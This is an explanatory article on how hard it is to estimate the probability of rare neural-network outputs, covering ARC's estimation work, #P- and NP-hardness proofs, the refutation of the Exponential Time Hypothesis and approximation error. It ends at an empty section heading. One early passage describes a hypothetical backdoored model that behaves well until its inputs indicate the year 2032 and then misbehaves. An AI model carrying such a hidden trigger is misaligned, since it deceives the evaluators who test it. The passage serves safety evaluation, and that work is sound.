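# Computational hardness of estimating rare neural network outputs and the no-coincidence conjecture

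## The estimation problem and the complexity terms it needs

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers of simple arithmetic, using many numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. The output probability, p, is the chance that the network's output has a stated property when its input is drawn at random from a stated distribution. For example, the property might be that a chatbot's reply contains working instructions for a weapon, or that a language model's next word is "tree". An output with the property is a rare output when p is so small that random testing within the available budget will probably never find one.

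The estimation problem is whether an algorithm can compute p for a rare output, or at least approximate it, and how much computation that takes. It belongs partly to machine learning and partly to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Complexity theorists have spent decades studying similar problems about logical formulas, graphs and circuits instead of neural networks. Much of the recent interest comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. ARC researchers also proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is roughly that a circuit with an extremely improbable property always has a short explanation that a program can check.

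### The problem

The formal statement is short. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from an input distribution D, a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x), and a yes/no property C that equals 1 when the output has the property and 0 when it does not. The task is to estimate, efficiently,

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

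M is deterministic here, but this loses little generality because any random numbers a model uses can be counted as part of its input. C must also be a program, but this restriction is fairly loose because the program can itself run a language model. To formalize "M writes buggy code", for example, Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second language model whether M's output contains bugs and setting C to 1 if the reply ends in "yes".

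Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an engineering assistant as its example. The input is a project description, the output is a proposed action, and C is a "catastrophe detector" that flags actions leading to large-scale harm. Nobody knows how to build a reliable detector like this, and ARC treats that as a separate problem. Given C, estimating p is a purely mathematical problem. If C is itself a neural network, then M followed by C is one larger network with a single yes/no output, and p is the fraction of inputs (weighted by D) on which that output is yes.

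Events too rare to appear in testing matter partly because of volume. A system that handles a billion requests a day will produce an output with p = 10⁻⁹ about once a day. The inputs may also change after testing, either because users search for prompts that break the system or because the world has changed, and an event that was negligible under the old distribution may be common under the new one. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes a model that behaves well on every input until the documents it is given indicate that the year is 2032, and then does something else entirely. Testers would struggle to forge a convincing set of newspapers from 2032, but they could randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, to define a broad distribution in which a few inputs happen to look right. The probability of bad behavior on that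 distribution would be tiny but not zero, and a good enough estimator would detect it without anyone having to find an input that triggers it. ARC acknowledges that if the testers' distribution leaves out the trigger altogether, even an accurate value of p on that distribution would not reveal the problem.

### Why sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the model on n random inputs and report the fraction of outputs with the property. This works well when p is comfortably larger than 1/n. If p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 10⁶, the chance that no output has the property is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁶), or about 99.9%. If p were 10⁻²⁰, the chance would be 99.999999999999%. The estimate is almost certainly zero in both cases, so the test can barely distinguish two values of p that differ by a factor of a hundred billion. Even a billion samples would miss an event with p = 10⁻⁹ more than a third of the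 time.

Wu and Hilton built an experiment around exactly this range. They took three small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, among them random strings of hexadecimal characters, of Python code and of Spanish. Each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, was an independent random draw. The "catastrophe" was harmless: the model gives its highest score to one particular target token. To learn the true probabilities they ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for every distribution, and then chose 256 target tokens with values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods under test had to make do with 2¹⁶ model calls, which is 65,536. At that budget plain sampling expects fewer than one hit even for the most common targets. (The reference values get thin as well at the bottom of the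 range, where 4.3 billion runs yield about four hits.)

Two families of methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each input that produces the token by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. The other family, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, can give an estimate even if no sampled input produces the token. Their best version records the network's internal state just before the final step on n inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so n real samples give n² synthetic ones. With 65,536 real samples, that makes over four billion, enough in principle to estimate probabilities as low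 as 10⁻⁹.

But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, and sometimes this is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen output is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the 256 bits as fair coin flips, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This estimate is unproven, but few people would doubt it. Estimating how often an output occurs can therefore be far easier than finding an input that produces it.

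Empirical work has not moved far beyond this benchmark. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) still use the same one- to four-layer models. They find that methods that search for inputs often return zero for the rarest tokens, and that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily one penalizes underestimates. Asking whether a better method could work for every network requires some terms from complexity theory.

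### Circuits, classes and reductions

A Boolean circuit consists of wires that each carry a 0 or a 1 and gates that each compute the AND, OR or NOT of their inputs. The circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. This is true of two of the four possible inputs, so p = 1/2 for uniformly random bits. Any neural network that runs on a digital computer can be expressed as a large Boolean circuit, so theorems about circuits are relevant to networks.

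An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Evaluating a circuit on one input runs in polynomial time because it takes about one step per gate. Trying every input takes too many steps to qualify. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion evaluations a second would take about 40 trillion years. Theorists call polynomial-time algorithms "efficient", a convention that has proved useful even though it includes impractical algorithms that need n¹⁰⁰ steps.

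For the main classes of problems, one small formula from ARC's article will do:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each bracket is a clause, each variable is true or false, and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes all three clauses true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula of this shape, with at most three variables per clause, has a satisfying assignment. It is in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For this formula, one such proof is the assignment that sets every variable to true.

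The class coNP contains the yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. One example is "Is this formula false under every assignment?", because a single satisfying assignment proves the answer is no. "Does this network never produce the catastrophic output?" has the same form, since a single input that produces that output proves the answer is no. A proof that the answer is yes has to account for every input, and no known method always keeps such a proof short for large formulas or circuits.

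#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP: how many satisfying assignments are there? For the formula above the count is 20. Each clause is false under exactly one setting of its three variables, which leaves the other two variables free and so rules out 4 of the 32 assignments. Any two of the clauses demand opposite values of some shared variable in order to fail, so no assignment breaks two at once, and 32 − 12 = 20. A random assignment therefore satisfies the formula with probability 20/32, or 5/8. The sum is easy only because the failures never overlap. In a large formula they overlap in complicated ways, and simple subtraction no longer works. Counting is also at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero.

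A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. We can reduce this problem to another by redrawing the network so that a line joins two people exactly when they are *not* friends. A group of 300 mutual friends then becomes a group of 300 with no lines among them, so any fast program for finding unlinked groups would also find groups of friends. It follows that if groups of friends are hard to find, so are unlinked groups. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does. Tens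 of thousands of problems, including satisfiability, reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that correctly answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. An algorithm can find a full solution to a satisfiable 3-SAT formula even if its oracle answers only "yes" or "no". It sets x₁ to true and asks whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If the answer is yes, it keeps the value; if no, it switches x₁ to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable, so a formula with five variables takes five questions. Theorists use such oracles to measure how much harder one problem is than another.

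The last distinction is between worst case and average case. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input to an algorithm, while an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs from a stated distribution. The gap can be enormous. For example, a random formula might have 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, where each clause contains three different randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability 1/2. Any fixed assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. A program that prints "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is therefore right almost every time on these random formulas, but it is wrong on every formula with no negations, because setting all variables to true satisfies it. In the estimation problem, the inputs are whole networks, so the question is whether a method works for every network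 or only for typical ones. A trained network is not a typical sample from any simple distribution, and ARC warns that treating one as a random network would give a terrible estimate of how often it misbehaves.

### What remains unproved

NP-hardness shows that a problem is difficult only if some problems in NP are difficult, which nobody has proved. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) describes the P versus NP question as whether every problem with efficiently verifiable solutions also has efficiently computable ones. The question was open then and remains open in December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof "is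 not far". Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle the question soon.

So the hardness results in this subject are conditional, and the assumptions behind such results can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability needs exponential time in the worst case, was a standard assumption until October 2026. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains how it was refuted. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. Results that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still far slower than polynomial time. The discovery doesn't help much in practice. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new satisfiability algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

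News in the other direction came the following month, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23 that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The theorem shows that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that resembles the determinant without its minus signs. This makes it more believable that some counting problems are inherently hard, but it does not settle the question for Boolean circuits, whose gates may do things that adding and multiplying numbers cannot.

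Nine concrete problems, ranging from logical formulas to random networks, test how far these limits reach, and three questions recur across them. How hard is it to compute p exactly? If exact computation is infeasible, how hard is it to approximate p, say to within a factor of two? And where every known method requires searching exponentially many inputs, is there a short explanation that a fast program could use, together with the network, to confirm that the rare output really is rare? ARC concedes that accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, but is betting that safety requires less. If a network misbehaves because training selected weights that make it misbehave, then the relevant information was available during training, and an estimator might recover it using a similar amount of compute.

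## Networks that compute logical formulas: why exact output probabilities are #P-hard

The proof that estimation is NP-hard in general is short, because a small neural network can evaluate any logical formula. An algorithm that computed p exactly for every network could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula, and theorists have good reasons to think no efficient algorithm can do that.

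### Turning a formula into a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. One common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x and y are each 0 or 1, with 1 standing for true, then

NOT x = 1 − x

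x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The sum x + y − 1 equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and is zero or negative otherwise, so applying ReLU to it gives AND. Likewise, 1 − x − y equals 1 only when both inputs are 0, which is the only case where OR is false.

The same trick works for many inputs at once, which keeps the network shallow. 3-SAT formulas are in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning they are ANDs of clauses. For a clause whose literals (variables or negated variables) are a, b and c, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A last neuron subtracts these values from 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 if no clause is false and 0 otherwise. A formula with m clauses needs m neurons in one layer and one in the next, however many variables it has. The weights are all 1, −1 or 0, so the difficulty does not come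 from weights with many digits.

For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the two clause neurons compute u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃), and the output is ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | u₁ | u₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
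| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four of the eight rows end in 1, so p = 4/8 = 1/2 for uniformly random bits. (This formula has a shortcut. When x₁ = 0 it reduces to x₂, and when x₁ = 1 it reduces to x₃, so it is true half the time either way.) For any CNF formula with n variables,

p = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ.

Multiplying the exact value of p by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of 3-SAT formulas is as hard as any problem in #P, so computing p exactly is #P-hard. Even deciding whether p > 0 is NP-hard, because p is positive exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment gives a network with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is far too small to detect by random testing.

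### Toda's theorem

#P-hardness is a much stronger statement than NP-hardness. An NP question has the form "is there an x such that...?", where a computer can quickly check any given x. Many natural questions have more layers. For example, "is there a system prompt under which this model gives no harmful reply to any user message?" has the form "is there an x such that for every y...?", and one could add a third layer, a fourth, and so on. The polynomial hierarchy is the collection of all such questions with a fixed number of layers, provided that x, y and the rest are reasonably short and that the final check is fast.

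Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that any question in the polynomial hierarchy can be answered in polynomial time with an oracle for exact counting. His proof first uses random choices to replace each "there is" and "for every" with a question about whether the number of solutions is odd or even. It then removes the randomness by computing the answer from one exact count. By contrast, nobody knows how to answer even the two-layer questions in polynomial time with an oracle for NP.

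So a fast algorithm for exact output probabilities would imply P = NP, but the converse is not known to hold. If P = NP, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time, but exact counting might still be hard.

### Networks with real-valued inputs

Language models take in tokens, which a computer stores as bits, so the argument above applies to them directly. Networks that steer aircraft or classify sensor readings take in real numbers, and there the simple construction fails. Consider

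(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂).

The first two clauses require exactly one variable to be true, and the last two require the variables to be equal, so no assignment satisfies the formula. But if both inputs are 1/2, every clause neuron computes ReLU(1 − 1/2 − 1/2) = 0, and the network outputs 1.

Researchers encountered this problem while studying verification, the task of deciding whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a verification program for ReLU networks and a proof that the problem is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

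In the hardness half, Katz and colleagues had attached a small sub-network to each input to force it close to 0 or 1, but that sub-network in fact accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes

z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. This is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring z = 0 leaves exactly the true/false assignments. (Katz and colleagues fixed this half in a later version too, in a slightly different way.)

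The other half has to show that a "yes" answer has a short proof. Sälzer and Lange's proof is a list of which ReLUs are active and which output zero, because an input that triggers the forbidden output may contain real numbers with too many digits to write down. Once that list is fixed, everything the network computes is linear, and linear programming can find such an input, or rule one out, in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, because there are only a constant number of lists to try. Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

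In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, treating inputs as discrete at the finest resolution a machine can represent. Their "violation rate", the number of violating inputs divided by the number of allowed ones, equals p when inputs are uniformly distributed. #P-completeness doesn't follow automatically from NP-completeness, so they needed a reduction that matches satisfying assignments with violating inputs one to one, which makes the two counts equal. They found it in the proof by Katz and colleagues. The match depends on excluding fractional inputs, as the repaired sub-network does.

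Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the region contains both, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, it finds violations for 8,951 of the 10,201 input pairs, a rate of 87.7%. Marzari and colleagues found that the algorithm becomes infeasible on moderately large networks.

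Discretization isn't essential to the hardness either. Suppose the inputs are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange's sub-network no longer helps, since a random real number is exactly 0 or 1 with probability zero. But a pair of ReLUs can round each input to a bit:

b = ReLU(K(x − 1/2)) − ReLU(K(x − 1/2) − 1).

This is 0 for x up to 1/2 and 1 for x above 1/2 + 1/K, with a steep ramp in between. The chance that at least one of n inputs lands on a ramp is at most n/K. With K = 4n × 2ⁿ, the probability that the formula network outputs 1 is within a quarter of 2⁻ⁿ of (number of satisfying assignments)/2ⁿ. Multiplying this probability by 2ⁿ and rounding therefore gives the exact count. K is enormous, but writing it down takes only slightly more than n bits.

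### Restricted architectures

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study whether the hard cases of verification arise only in large or unusual networks, so that some natural restriction would exclude them. Most of the results show that verification remains hard under such restrictions.

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so one can check the regions one at a time. With ℓ layers (counting the output layer), n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs, there may be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For a thousand neurons in one hidden layer, this is about a million regions with two inputs and about 10⁶⁰ with twenty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm for deciding whether a network ever produces a positive output can avoid having d in the exponent of n, even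 with one hidden layer, unless two complexity classes that theorists expect to differ (FPT and W[1]) are equal. The problem is also NP-hard with a single real input if the number of layers can grow.

These results concern yes/no questions, but they also apply to p, because deciding whether a ReLU network ever produces a positive output is the same as deciding whether p > 0. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so if the output is positive at one point, it is positive throughout a small region around that point. A Gaussian input falls in that region with positive probability.

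Narrow networks can be hard to verify too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that ReLU verification becomes hard at essentially the width where networks start to be expressive, so limiting the width cannot by itself make it tractable. Replacing the ReLUs with the identity function does help. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that such a network computes only weighted sums plus constants, and verifying it is a linear program.

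Yet even there p can be hard to compute. Take a single neuron with 0/1 inputs and positive whole-number weights, and let the property be that the weighted sum is at least t. Deciding whether p > 0 is trivial: set every input to 1 and look at the total. But suppose the weights are 3, 5 and 8. Five of the eight subsets have a sum of at least 8, and three have a sum of at least 9, so two subsets, {8} and {3, 5}, add up to exactly 8. Two exact values of p thus reveal whether any subset of the weights hits a chosen target, which is the NP-hard problem Subset Sum. (With independent Gaussian inputs the weighted sum is itself Gaussian, and p takes one line to calculate, so the input distribution matters as well.)

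The same gap between deciding and counting appears in formulas with only two literals per clause. An efficient algorithm can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that turns any 3-SAT formula into two such formulas, only a constant factor larger, whose numbers of satisfying assignments differ by exactly the number for the original formula. Counting satisfying assignments is therefore as hard for formulas with two literals per clause as it is for 3-SAT formulas.

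### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These reductions rule out polynomial-time algorithms under standard assumptions, but they don't determine how much time the hard cases take. For sharper bounds, theorists rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. A better algorithm might lower the exponent, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to n.

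AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced the October 2026 refutations. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), times a polynomial, for formulas with any fixed limit on clause length. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm. An internal Claude model found its core without human input. Both algorithms count satisfying assignments as well as detect them, so they are directly relevant to exact output probabilities. Simpler proofs followed, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports on an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

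Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses share x₂, so we can't count the satisfying assignments of each clause separately and multiply the counts. Instead, we replace x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ and score each clause with a polynomial that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Multiplying the scores and summing over all assignments gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause no longer involves x₂, so we can multiply the separate counts to get 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope, −2, we can extrapolate back to T = 0 and recover the count of 5. The real algorithm applies the same idea to large formulas, choosing blends that break the formula into nearly independent pieces at several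 values of T. Most of the computation goes into finding the slopes.

The savings start only at input sizes far too large to arise in practice. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant hidden in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the bound would beat trying every assignment only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm behind the best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and still estimated that it would overtake the best existing methods for general 3-SAT only at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

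The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results above do not depend on ETH. Other bounds did, including the claim by Froese and colleagues that enumerating regions is essentially the best possible way to verify a ReLU network. That claim may still be true, and their result about FPT and W[1] does not depend on ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] to recover some of the bounds that ETH used to provide.

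Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Its counting version is that no algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of every CNF formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The network built from a formula has roughly as many connections as the formula has symbols, so under this hypothesis no algorithm computes p exactly for every network with s connections in, say, 2^(s^0.99) steps. This bound is only slightly weaker than the one ETH would have given.

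### Networks with far more gates than inputs

Even setting the constants aside, the new algorithms are of little use for most networks. They apply to formulas, so someone who wants to use them on a circuit has to translate the circuit first. The standard translation gives every gate its own variable. For a gate z = x OR y, it adds the clauses

(not x or z) and (not y or z) and (x or y or not z),

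which together force z to have the right value. A final clause requires the circuit's output to be true. Each input determines the value of every gate, so the formula has exactly as many satisfying assignments as the circuit has inputs with output 1. The translation preserves the count, but a circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a formula with N = n + s variables.

Trying every input takes about 2ⁿ evaluations, however many gates there are. The new algorithms' running time depends on N instead. The formula has only about three clauses per variable, so OpenAI's better bound for sparse formulas applies, with an exponent proportional to N/√(log N). This is faster than trying every input only if the circuit has fewer than roughly n√(log n) gates, which is barely more than the number of inputs.

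For a circuit with 1,000 input bits and a million gates, the exponent would be about 1,001,000/3.7, or 270,000, if the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm natural. Exhaustive search takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations, which is infeasible but still far less work than 2^270,000 steps. Language models have even more gates per input bit. The smallest GPT-2 model takes at most 1,024 tokens, about 16,000 bits, and has 124 million weights, each of which accounts for many gates.

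The same obstacle appears outside machine learning. Fortnow points out that the refutation gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for problems that require a connected set of points in a graph, where a natural encoding uses about n log n variables, too many for a subexponential running time. Networks like the two-layer ones above are the exceptions. They compute a formula with short clauses directly in terms of their inputs, so they need no translation and the subexponential bound applies in terms of n.

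### Hard networks and trained networks

These hardness results are all about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for deciding whether p > 0 fails on some networks, but the networks used in the proof are built from hard formulas. A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent on text or images ever produces networks like these, or whether it produces networks that are hard for some other reason.

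Exact verifiers typically use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLUs are active and discards those that quick estimates can rule out. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but *Reluplex* could analyze the networks of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, though still tiny compared with a language model. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that exact verification remains hard after random noise is added to the parameters, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to networks with finely tuned parameters.

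The hardness proof also depends on precision that matters little for safety. For a network with 1,000 input bits, an algorithm must distinguish p = 0 from p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. At the larger probability, a system that handled a billion random requests a day would produce the output about once every 10²⁹² days.

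## Rare events written as ORs and as ANDs: additive and multiplicative error

Few users would need an estimator to distinguish p = 0 from p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so approximating p is a natural goal. The difficulty depends on what counts as a good approximation and on the form of the rare event.

Two detectors read the same random bits. The first raises an alarm if any of a thousand listed combinations of conditions occurs, so it is an OR of ANDs. This form is called disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each AND in it is a term. The second raises an alarm only if all of a thousand safeguards fail, and each safeguard can fail in any of three ways, so it is an AND of ORs. This is conjunctive normal form (CNF), the form used in 3-SAT. A small ReLU network can compute either one.

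### Two kinds of error and their sample sizes

An estimate of p has additive error at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε. It is correct to within a multiplicative factor c if it lies between p/c and cp.

Additive error is cheap. If we run a network on n independent random inputs and report the fraction of hits, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a bad estimate:

Pr[additive error ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

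Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. The formula doesn't depend on p or the size of the network, so the same number of samples is enough for a circuit with three gates or a frontier language model.

For multiplicative error, what matters is the number of hits. Its average is np and, when p is small, its standard deviation is about √(np), so the typical relative error is 1/√(np). Take p = 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10¹⁰ samples, which produce 40 hits on average. The estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth if the actual number of hits is between 27 and 60, and the chance of that is about 99%. (For 95% confidence, 26 billion samples would do.) A standard form of the Chernoff bound gives a general guarantee: with

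n = 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p)

samples, the estimate lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p with probability at least 1 − δ. Because p is in the denominator, every extra factor of ten in rarity costs a factor of ten in samples.

Small additive error is easy to achieve partly because it is a weak requirement when p is small. If p is below 0.01, a program that prints "0" without looking at the network has an additive error below 0.01. We therefore can't use this guarantee to distinguish a network that misbehaves once in a thousand runs from one that never does. Shrinking ε to the scale of p makes the distinction possible, but the estimate then takes much more computation.

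Multiplicative estimation also separates the two detectors, while exact counting and additive estimation do not. By De Morgan's laws, negating a DNF formula gives a CNF formula. For example, NOT((x₁ and x₂) or x₃) is the same as (not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₃). If one is true with probability p, the other is true with probability 1 − p, so an exact algorithm for either form works for both. Subtracting an additive estimate from 1 leaves the size of its error unchanged, but subtracting a multiplicative estimate from 1 can make the relative error huge. Suppose a DNF formula is true with probability 1 − 10⁻¹². An estimate within 1% could be 0.995, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.005 for an event whose true probability is 10⁻¹². *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) points out that there is no known efficient reduction between the two approximate counting problems, and that Karp and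 Luby, who solved the DNF problem, thought it highly unlikely that their method could be adapted to CNF.

### Why the AND of ORs is hard

A CNF formula with n variables has either p = 0 or p ≥ 2⁻ⁿ. An estimate within a factor c of p lies between p/c and cp, so it is zero if p = 0 and positive if p > 0. The estimate therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable, however large c is, which makes multiplicative approximation for CNF NP-hard.

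Randomized algorithms face the same obstacle. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that a randomized algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) gives a short proof of a fact it calls folklore: if a randomized polynomial-time algorithm approximates a quantity to within a relative error below 1, then deciding whether the quantity is zero is in BPP. Such an algorithm for CNF formulas would put all of NP inside BPP, which theorists find about as implausible as P = NP.

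One might suspect that the trouble comes only from p = 0, and that an estimator could work well on formulas that somebody has promised are satisfiable. It can't, as a small construction shows. Start with any formula F, add a switch variable t and 100 extra variables, and arrange the clauses as follows. If t is true, F must hold and the extra variables are free. If t is false, every other variable must be true. The new formula is still in CNF, and it has

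1 + 2¹⁰⁰ × (number of satisfying assignments of F)

satisfying assignments. It is always satisfiable, but the count is 1 if F is unsatisfiable and more than 2¹⁰⁰ otherwise. An estimate within a factor of a trillion would reveal which.

Telling zero from nonzero is easy for some kinds of function. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) contrasts satisfiability with the same question about circuits that add and multiply numbers. If such a circuit has moderate degree and computes a nonzero polynomial, the polynomial is nonzero at most of the points in a large enough range, so a few random trials will find one. A satisfiable CNF formula, by contrast, may be true for only one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs.

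For many other problems, deciding whether p = 0 is easy and only the approximation is in doubt. If a crude estimate of p is possible in polynomial time for these problems, a fine one usually is too. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm estimates p for every network to within a factor of 1,000. If 73 copies of a network run on independent inputs, the probability that all 73 outputs have the property is p⁷³. The algorithm estimates p⁷³ to within a factor of 1,000, so the 73rd root of its estimate is within a factor of 1,000^(1/73), or about 1.1, of p. With 695 copies the factor is 1.01, and the algorithm still runs in polynomial time because the combined network is only 695 times larger. The argument works only if several copies joined by AND still belong to the same class of problems, as they do for CNF formulas, circuits and neural networks.

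The textbook chapter *Randomness and Counting* describes counting problems as having a richer structure than the corresponding decision problems, because some #P-complete counts are easy to approximate and others are NP-hard to approximate. An algorithm that can call a satisfiability solver can use random hashing to approximate even the hard ones efficiently.

### The Karp-Luby algorithm

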